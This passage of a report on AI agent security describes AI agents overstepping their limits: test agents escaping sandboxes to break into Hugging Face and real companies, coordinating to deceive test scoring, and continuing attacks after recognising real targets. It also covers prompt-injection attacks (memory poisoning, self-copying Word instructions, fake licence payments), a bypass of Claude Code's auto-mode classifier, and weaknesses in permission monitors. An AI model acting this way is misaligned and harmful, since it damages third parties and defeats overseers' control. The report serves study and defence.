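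Most of an agent's commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic's other figures are more persuasive. When Claude presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected 39% of the plans, so they were willing to disagree when a question seemed worth their time. But 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about terminal commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The commentary *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding 7* also says many people clicked yes "mostly without thinking".

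So the researchers' doubts about confirmation were well founded. Anthropic's response was to take most of the decisions away from the user.

### How auto mode works

Auto mode first lets through actions that can't do much harm. Claude may read and search files freely, and it may edit files inside the current project, where programmers can usually review and reverse the changes. Permissions the user granted earlier still apply, but auto mode suspends any that are broad enough to let Claude run any program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

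Everything else goes to a classifier. In the version Anthropic described in March, the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked in two stages. The first stage gave a quick yes or no and leaned towards blocking. If it flagged an action for blocking, the second stage reviewed the same information with more careful reasoning. The second stage allowed many harmless actions that the first had flagged, and it added only a modest delay because most actions had already passed the first stage.

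The classifier receives only the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes. Anthropic removes the web pages, files and command results Claude has read, so hostile text in them can't influence the classifier directly. It also removes Claude's own explanations, because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision. If text on a web page leads Claude to try to send a password file to a stranger, the classifier should detect that the user never asked for this. A separate detector scans incoming text and adds a warning for Claude when it finds a possible injection.

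When the classifier blocks something, Claude receives the reason and may look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

Anthropic designed auto mode largely to deal with cases where Claude does more than the user asked. Its staff had seen Claude delete shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, and upload an engineer's access key to an internal system. When another user asked Claude to cancel "my job", meaning a task on a group of shared computers, Claude tried to delete the task whose name looked like the closest match. None of these cases involved an attacker, but auto mode's classifier also helps against attackers because it evaluates each action regardless of why Claude proposed it.

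### The first results, and the difficulty with consent

In Anthropic's tests, the first version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees' agents. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone dangerously beyond its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. Adding the second stage had reduced wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it had also raised the share of dangerous cases missed from 6.6% to 17%.

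The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic called the 17% figure "the honest number" and said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not obviously permit Claude to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

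Later research supports this diagnosis. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the permission checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. Codex's checker missed 92% of these actions, Qwen Code's missed 80%, and Claude Code's missed 67% in one comparison and 42% in another. Adding an explicit statement of what the user had authorised reduced the miss rate to 8% for Claude Code and to between 20% and 26% for the others. The checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions.

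Replacing the checker with a stronger model from the same vendor did not reduce the number of excessive actions missed in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code the misses almost disappeared, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict, which made the software block the action. The software then also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions, up from 23. These tests used only 24 excessive actions for Claude Code and 35 for Qwen Code, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction. Vendors may gain more by asking users clearly what they permit than by using a stronger model to judge vague requests.

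### The study of 1,053 developers

On 14 August 2026, five months after introducing auto mode, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It later extended the default to all plans, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

Anthropic justified the August change mainly with a study of 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research company. They did programming tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through, the software replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Nothing harmful would run, but the testers didn't know that, or which aspect of their behaviour was being studied.

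Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused a dangerous command. Auto mode would have blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

Auto mode allowed only six commands that a person refused, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. On this evidence, keeping human approval as a second check would have added almost nothing.

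However, the testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, and being paid to take part gave them a reason to finish quickly. Programmers protecting their own passwords or a working business might read more carefully, although the approval rates from real use don't suggest that most do. Anthropic also chose to compare auto mode with ordinary users clicking through requests, rather than with a careful reviewer or an agent in a sandbox. Because the dangerous command was obvious, the study can't show how well people or auto mode would recognise a harmful command that looked routine.

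Anthropic found a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users choose the mode themselves, perhaps according to the task. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

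### The test of 720 attacks

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to evaluate how well coding agents resist prompt injection. It prepared 72 scenarios in which hostile text was meant to make an agent steal data, commit fraud or trick someone into giving up a password, and it ran each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attempts succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with its comparable automatic review. OpenAI had released a newer version of that review by the time Anthropic published the results.

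Auto mode contributed little to this result. With all permission checks off, attacks on the same Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The result is good evidence that the models resist attacks, but much weaker evidence that the classifier stops them.

The attacks were also not adapted to the system under test. Trajectory Labs developed them against an older model, Opus 4.7, and the newer models were tested against the same attacks unchanged. This makes the comparison between products fair, but the test is easier than one with an adaptive attacker. The ten runs of each scenario also repeated the same attack. If each scenario is counted as one trial, 72 failed attacks are compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 4% on similar scenarios.

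Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran a harder two-week test of the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks in the second round were new to Anthropic, so the improvement probably wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had seen.

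Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, but wanted more independent confirmation that it resisted injection. He doubted that any version could recognise a malicious software package whose installation looked like a normal part of the job. By the end of August, Rehberger had found a bypass for auto mode that worked in most of his attempts.

### The case for sandboxes

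Rehberger concluded that an unattended coding agent should run in a sandbox with restricted network access, out of reach of the programmer's personal files and access keys. Willison agreed that this was the only safe arrangement wherever attackers might be interested. A sandbox cuts off the agent's access to most private data and most ways of sending it out, so it can protect against an attack without having to detect it.

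The network restrictions need care, as was already clear from Anthropic's file uploads. Codex ran on OpenAI's servers with a suggested list of sites for downloading common software. In August 2025 Rehberger found that the list included a Microsoft domain on which anyone could rent a server, and he used it to take control of the agent. A sandbox also can't make the agent's output trustworthy, because hostile text may lead the agent to write a weakness into a program that the user later runs elsewhere.

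Even so, vendors have often left sandboxes optional. Google told SC Media in 2025 that the security of Gemini CLI, its coding agent for the terminal, centred on "robust, multi-layered sandboxing". Tracebit, a security company that had just found a way to steal data through Gemini CLI, pointed out that the agent ran without a sandbox by default. Google showed a permanent red warning to anyone using it without one. Google had fixed the flaw Tracebit found in four weeks, but users who kept the default had no sandbox to protect them from later flaws.

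Anthropic explains the reluctance to use sandboxes fairly well. It describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability and many tasks need the network or other parts of the computer. For example, a programmer who wants an agent to test a website against a real database must first give it access to that database. Each exception takes work and weakens the isolation. Auto mode needs almost no configuration, so people are more likely to leave it on.

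There is good reason to prefer auto mode to no protection, but users can also combine it with a sandbox. At launch in March, Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. Its August announcement did not repeat that advice, and recommended only that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. The handbook still describes auto mode as suited to limited tasks with sandboxing and verification. Users who accept the defaults get the classifier but have to set up the sandbox separately.

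## Test agents that broke into real systems, 2026

Advice to run an agent in a sandbox assumes that the agent can't get out. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped a sandbox during a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Within two weeks Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents in their own tests had also acted against real organisations. All these agents were working on tasks their testers had given them, and no outside attacker had hijacked them, but they went much further than the testers intended.

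### Why laboratories test models' hacking ability

AI companies test how well a model can hack to learn which safeguards it needs before release. One common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic began with 40 such exercises in February 2025 and added harder ones as its models improved, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. Willison dates the ExploitGym paper to 11 May 2026.

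Released models normally have classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. Testers switch these off because a blocked model gets the same score as one that lacks the skill, and because a determined criminal might later get around the classifiers. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it leaves the isolation of the test as the main protection for people outside it.

Security engineers settled the principles of isolation long before language models existed. Each program should have only the access it needs, networks should be divided so that a break-in can't spread, and no system should rely on a single barrier. Anthropic accepts that testing without the usual safeguards is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". OpenAI applied the same principles in 2023 by running ChatGPT's code interpreter without internet access. By 2026 its test agents often needed to install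 software, which made complete isolation less convenient.

### The flaw in OpenAI's isolation

OpenAI's sandboxes for these tests had no direct connection to the internet. Agents got software packages through Artifactory, a program on OpenAI's research network that fetched packages from outside and stored copies. Because Artifactory could communicate with both the agents and the internet, the isolation depended on its having no flaw that an agent could exploit, but it had several. Many sandboxes also shared one Artifactory login, although their agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

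In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says that agents in training runs began leaving messages for each other in Artifactory in May, and that by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed examples of both the messages and the internet access at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents disabled Artifactory by overloading it, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator control of it.

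OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared login, blocked the flaw it had found and reported it to the program's developer. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), it resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, believing it had solved the problem. On 8 July agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board by a different method. The incident-response managers had not understood that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

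Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, using flaws in its software and logins that its users had accidentally exposed online. They ran programs on 41 of its servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached five customer datasets, according to a Hugging Face statement quoted in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). On 19 July other test agents took administrator control of part of OpenAI's research network, which set off the alert that led OpenAI to connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in.

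OpenAI had clear warnings from its own monitoring. Its repair in early July, like many vendors' fixes for prompt injection, closed the known route but left the agents connected to the same program, Artifactory. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the sandboxes after the break-in, and it could have kept the tests paused until it had done so. Rehberger's 2025 attacks on Codex and on Claude's sandbox were also relevant warnings. They involved outside addresses rather than an internal program, but in each one the way out was a service that the sandbox trusted.

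OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of its internal coding agents, but had focused much less on research tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, but it is believable because the agents were often very explicit about their plans.

### METR's investigation

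OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The others ran on a version of the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol without its hacking filters.

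OpenAI and Hugging Face both described the break-in as an attempt to find answers to the test. METR reached a different conclusion after reading the agents' messages and reasoning. Many agents had tasks that could not be completed in the intended way. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks cannot be completed that way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

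Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained each flag, so hundreds of them began looking for ways to deceive it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how scoring worked. OpenAI had never switched on the check they expected, so the flags they already had would probably have passed.

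METR's explanation implies that hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' reason for attacking Hugging Face, but dropping the impossible tasks might have removed much of it.

The agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task but joined because it might help the group. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes an agent that refused because it considered the activity malicious.

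OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine, excluded its own safeguards and response from the investigation, and could remove confidential information from the text. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes it. Another commenter on LessWrong criticised these "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the access that the US transport safety board gets after a crash. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

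Three people could not read all the material, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse it. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but could not rule it out. The size of the attack is fairly well established, because the researchers could match messages to the agents that wrote them. The account of the agents' motive is less certain, although the quoted reasoning supports it.

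METR did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour. It had called for inquiries that would, and acknowledged that they could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI found in its own review that unauthorised probing of the surrounding systems had increased during one of the research model's training runs, in which the model was sometimes rewarded for it. One of METR's investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot".

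### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. It found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations in six runs, which made up three separate incidents. All three involved test environments from Irregular, a company that builds them and helps run them. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

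In the most damaging incident, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. The model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into its systems. It obtained logins and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the company was real but continued.

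Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site that programmers use. Fifteen real computers downloaded and ran it in the hour or so before the site removed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the logins it collected there to get further into that company's systems. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

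An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found evidence that the company had no connection with the exercise.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This fairly describes how Claude reached the internet, since it used a connection that was already open and its instructions had misled it about where it was. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company after recognising that it was real. Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better to evidence that a target is real, but acknowledges that three incidents in different exercises can't establish this.

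No outside researcher appears to have warned Anthropic about this mistake. But testing every connection before running an attacking agent in a supposedly sealed network is basic security practice, and neither company did it thoroughly enough. Anthropic says such checks, or live monitoring of the tests, could have exposed the problem sooner. The earliest incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them either.

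### Internet access granted on purpose

AISI had given its agents internet access, so they did not have to escape. It wanted to measure what a model could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, including the freedom to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at exercises on two simulated networks. In ten of these attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35.

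In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It used several invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. An agent also attempted prompt injection by planting hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools to read. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

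A mistake in some of the exercises led agents to believe they could succeed only by going outside the task. But agents also misbehaved when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly. According to Pinsent Masons, AISI had not told the agents which uses of the internet were forbidden. AISI had thought models with safety training might not need such instructions.

AISI had considered the danger of open internet access and accepted it for earlier, weaker models. It admits that it was too slow to revisit this decision as models improved, even though it already used finer network controls in its other tests. Nakano and colleagues had foreseen the need for such a review in 2021, when they warned that a model might misuse the web by itself, as happened here.

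The timing also counts against AISI, whose report Willison introduced with the words "It happened again." The agents' activity began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement and two days after Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests. By then, an evaluator had good reason to ask what its own agents might do with a connection they already had. However, OpenAI had described an escape, so its announcement didn't directly address a test with open access, and Anthropic had not yet published anything.

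### How these cases differ from hijacking

In these tests, testers, not attackers, set the goals, and the agents chose harmful ways to pursue them. Training a model to ignore instructions in hostile web pages would therefore have done little to prevent this.

Controls on an agent's actions can work whether an attacker has hijacked the agent or it is acting on its own. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that Codex's automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked from the Hugging Face incident. Restricting network access also limits an agent in either case, but the restriction has to be stronger in these tests than in an ordinary product. Rehberger himself found the gaps in the allow-lists of the coding agents he hijacked, whereas OpenAI's agents discovered previously unknown flaws in the barrier around them.

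Agents that found the message board received requests and assignments from other agents, and METR thinks they may have treated these as instructions. If so, text from an unverified source changed what the agents did, much as in an indirect prompt injection, although OpenAI's own agents wrote it. OpenAI plans to train its models to resist such messages.

### Disclosure and changes

| Organisation | When the agents acted | When it identified the problem | When it told the public | Main changes |
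|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 21 July | Removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes; added separate layers of network isolation; extended monitoring of agents' reasoning |
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Expanding continuous monitoring of tests; checking outside partners more rigorously |
| AISI | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | 4 August | Requires a reason for internet access; introducing live monitoring; checking that tasks can be solved as intended |

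All three published within about a week of identifying what had happened (AISI's publication date comes from Cyber Daily). AISI stopped its tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert. OpenAI was much slower to recognise its problem. It saw agents gain forbidden internet access in May but did not give a full account of those earlier events until August.

OpenAI deserves some credit for its prompt announcement in July, but it would have had difficulty staying silent. Hugging Face had already published a notice about the intrusion on 16 July and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory during its investigation. Torr, an outside researcher quoted by Scientific American, suspected that some other companies might not have been as forthcoming.

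Pinsent Masons also mentions commentators who wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to advertise the models' power. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that Hugging Face discovered the break-in independently and that AISI does not sell models.

OpenAI's later changes go well beyond its repair in early July. High-risk tests now run behind two separate layers of network isolation, so one flaw in a supporting program should no longer be enough to let an agent out. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. Under that rule, the staff who investigated the alert on 27 June would probably have had to stop the test.

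Anthropic's and AISI's plans address the mistakes the two organisations found, but much depends on how they carry out those plans. Outsiders can more easily verify that a connection is blocked than that partners are being checked more rigorously. Both organisations said they intended to have METR review their incidents.

### California's suit against OpenAI

State officials began responding within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. On 3 August Iowa led a coalition of 15 states demanding an explanation, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Three weeks later the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena. California opened an investigation in September, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November.

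The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, removed their safeguards, tested them in a flawed environment and missed several weeks of signs that they had escaped. OpenAI's own technical report supports much of this account. The state must still show that OpenAI broke the law. Its two claims are that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares.

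Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to Xinhua, the company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If those figures are right, OpenAI seems less open than its long technical report suggests.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. This is open to dispute, because OpenAI says that its own alert on 19 July started the inquiry and that it then contacted Hugging Face. But Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days before that alert.

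OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. The incidents at Anthropic and AISI support its argument that the problem is widespread, but they don't explain why OpenAI let the test continue after the alert in June, or why it resumed testing so soon after finding that agents had taken over Artifactory.

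California wants civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court might count violations very differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The court orders it seeks could matter more, because they would make OpenAI's voluntary changes to its testing compulsory.

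## Which predicted attacks have happened

Most of the warnings of 2022 and 2023 were about attackers hijacking agents. Researchers have since demonstrated all the main predicted attacks, at least partly, on real products. Criminals have used only a few of them, and the known losses are small. Nobody hijacked the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so that break-in was not the kind of attack most of the warnings described.

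The table grades nine predictions, seven of them from the 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues. Willison made the prediction about bots in September 2022, and the one about coding assistants comes from tests that Greshake and colleagues ran on GitHub Copilot. A product counts as real if the public could use it at the time, even if a researcher stood in for the victim. A loss counts as documented if a real attacker took money, data or control of a system from an identifiable victim.

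| Prediction | Shown in a laboratory | Shown on a real product | Used by criminals with a documented loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders take over a bot by writing to it | May 2022: GPT-3 abandons its task | September 2022: a recruitment company's Twitter bot | No; pranks only |
| Data theft | February 2023: a mock assistant, unreliably | May 2023: an email, through two ChatGPT plugins | No; a few attempts on web pages by April 2026 |
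| Fraud | July 2026: 4 of 26 models pay for a fake licence | By May 2023: Bing Chat offers a false prize | No; live scam pages in July 2026, but no known victim |
| Remote control | 2023: a mock assistant | October 2024: Claude runs an attacker's program | No known case |
| Persistence through memory | 2023: a mock assistant | 2024: ChatGPT | No known case |
| Self-spreading messages | 2023: a mock assistant, first step only | July 2026: Copilot for Word | No known case |
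| Manipulated answers | July 2026: two models accept a fake website | By May 2023: Bing Chat gives false summaries | No; live pages try it, but no known victim |
| Spread between agents | August 2025: an experimental virus in demonstration repositories | Partly: the virus used flaws in four real coding agents | No known case |
| Attacks through coding assistants | 2023: small test programs | August 2025: at least eight coding agents | Yes, with little damage: the Cline release of February 2026 |

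Data theft moved from a mock assistant to a real product in about three months, while self-spreading text took three years. Some attacks required features that products did not yet have. ChatGPT, for example, had no long-term memory in 2023, and Rehberger attacked the memory feature in the same year that OpenAI added it. This fits what Greshake and colleagues expected, which was that the danger would grow as developers gave models more tools.

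Researchers had also predicted that an attack might deceive an agent that supervises others. Rehberger's bypass of Claude Code's auto mode in August 2026 came close to fitting this prediction. He arranged the files so that an ordinary-looking command would run his malicious program. In a few runs Claude noticed the program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the clean-up command. Willison later agreed with a reader that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed hostile instructions.

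### Instructions that persist in ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI gave ChatGPT a long-term memory in May 2024. The model could save a fact about the user with a tool call, and the software added saved facts to the model's input in later conversations. OpenAI decided not to ask the user to confirm each new memory.

Rehberger found that hostile text in a website, document or image could make ChatGPT save an attacker's instruction to its memory, which then carried over into every new conversation. In the Mac app, which lacked OpenAI's check on image addresses, a saved instruction made ChatGPT quietly send him everything in the user's chats. He later showed that a saved instruction could also make ChatGPT keep contacting a server for new instructions, which fulfilled the predictions about both memory and remote control.

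He could also plant a memory that made ChatGPT refuse to answer anything. A user would notice that at once, whereas the leak produced no visible sign. Asking users to confirm new memories might have helped more than confirmation steps do elsewhere, since people save memories much less often than they approve an agent's commands, and a strange memory would stand out.

The technique still worked after the flaw in the Mac app was fixed. According to Constantin, poisoned memory was one of four attacks on AI agents that research teams published within ten days in July 2026. Criminals are not known to have used it, but victims might not notice an attack because they would have little reason to check their saved memories.

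### Documents that copy their own instructions

Håkon Måløy, the Norwegian data scientist who found the self-copying flaw in Microsoft's Copilot for Word, hid his instructions from readers in tiny white letters on a white page. Copilot can still read them because it strips out colour and font size before it processes the text (Joos, 2026, *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*).

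Suppose an employee downloads a market analysis containing hidden instructions and asks Copilot to use it as a source for a financial report. Copilot may treat the instructions as part of the request. It may then alter the report, for example by halving the figures, and copy the instructions into it. If a colleague uses that report as a source or template, the same thing can happen again without the original file.

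Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft in March 2026 and published it on 28 July, 144 days later, withholding the exact text. Microsoft had issued two fixes by then, but the attack still worked, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. Microsoft's response counts as a partial mitigation.

This is much stronger evidence than the 2023 email test on a mock assistant, but it doesn't show how far such a document would spread. For each new copy, a person has to open the infected file with Copilot and pass the result on, and Copilot has to follow the instructions. Måløy showed that this cycle can repeat, but an outbreak would grow only if each infected document led, on average, to more than one other. Still, with 30 million paid Copilot seats, even a slow spread could reach many offices.

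### Attacks found in use

In April 2026 Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for prompt injections. Most of the matches were research papers, educational posts and security articles that discussed the attack. Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to filter these out. SecurityWeek reported that the remaining matches were pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, tricks to improve a site's search ranking, some helpful guidance and some malicious attacks.

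A small number of pages tried to make an AI system send out data, and one asked for the reader's passwords file and login keys. But Google saw few advanced attacks of the kind researchers had published in 2025. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's conclusion that criminals had not yet "productionized this research at scale". Google left social media for a later study, and an archive of public pages can't show what attackers send by email, which is how EchoLeak and the Superhuman attack would have reached their victims.

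By July there was better evidence of criminals trying to make money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on live websites. One site posed as documentation for programming software. Its hidden text told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the real site. In both cases the attackers had pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would find them.

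Zscaler then ran its own agent on the sites with 26 models. Four made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one, but no model did so when it could compare the two.

The fake licence goes a step beyond the fraud that Greshake and colleagues predicted. In their scenario an assistant recommends a scam to its user, whereas here the agent is meant to buy the licence itself. The scheme works only on an agent that can spend money. No victim has come forward, though few people would notice a missing $3. The site's owners were evidently not relying on agents alone, since the site also tried to cheat human programmers.

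Criminals can also buy tools for indirect prompt injection. *Notes from Underground*, published in July by the security company Proofpoint, reports that sellers on closed forums were developing and advertising them. Cybersecurity Dive's August coverage gives a price of $150 a month and reports that the hostile text can go into PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Proofpoint thinks attackers are preparing. That seems a fair reading, since sellers who advertise expect customers, but the advertisements don't show that the tools work or that anyone has used them successfully.

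One of the clearest cases on a live service involved Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in early December a developer found that the tool returned a long block of instructions for his AI agent instead of answers to ordinary queries. The agent was asked to provide his login name, email address and IP address, the location of his project's code, and its own task, instructions and tools.

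The developer sent none of this, and there is no evidence that any agent did. Alibaba called the text a security countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop returning such information as prompts. It blamed a high rate of requests, but that doesn't fully explain why the developer could still get the text with a single request. Another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour.

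Alibaba's case shows a limit of the usual advice to connect agents only to trusted services, because the text apparently came from Alibaba's real servers, with a valid security certificate. The case doesn't meet the standard for the table's last column, since it involves no criminal and no known loss.

### The Instagram takeovers

The table omits the largest documented loss from a manipulated assistant because the attack barely involved prompt injection. In March 2026 Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could resolve account problems, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Hackers found they could ask it to link their own email address to someone else's Instagram account and then reset the password. 404 Media first reported the attack in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*.

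Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) reports that the takeovers had been going on for months. They became much more visible after 31 May, when instructions began to spread on Telegram (Krebs on Security, 2026). That weekend, attackers defaced several prominent accounts with pro-Iranian images, including the dormant Obama White House account and that of the US Space Force's chief master sergeant. Other attackers advertised stolen account names for sale.

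Meta rushed out a patch over the weekend, and a spokesman said on Monday that the problem was fixed. On Tuesday more users reported losing their accounts, and people in the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. Meta later blamed a bug. It told the state of Maine in a notice that hackers had probably hijacked 20,225 accounts (Roth, 2026, *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta’s AI chatbot*).

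Willison wrote that the attack "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection. The hackers asked for a service the bot could provide, and nothing made them prove they owned the account. They hid nothing in a web page or an email, and apparently didn't need text that overrode Meta's instructions. An ordinary web form with the same powers would have had the same flaw. A model that resisted every known injection might also have complied, because the request looked like one from a real customer who had lost access to their email.

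The fix was deterministic code that blocks any change to the address until the account's owner has proved their identity. The case therefore supports David C's advice on limiting a model's tools. But counting its 20,225 accounts among the losses from prompt injection would greatly overstate those losses.

### Willison's forecast for 2026

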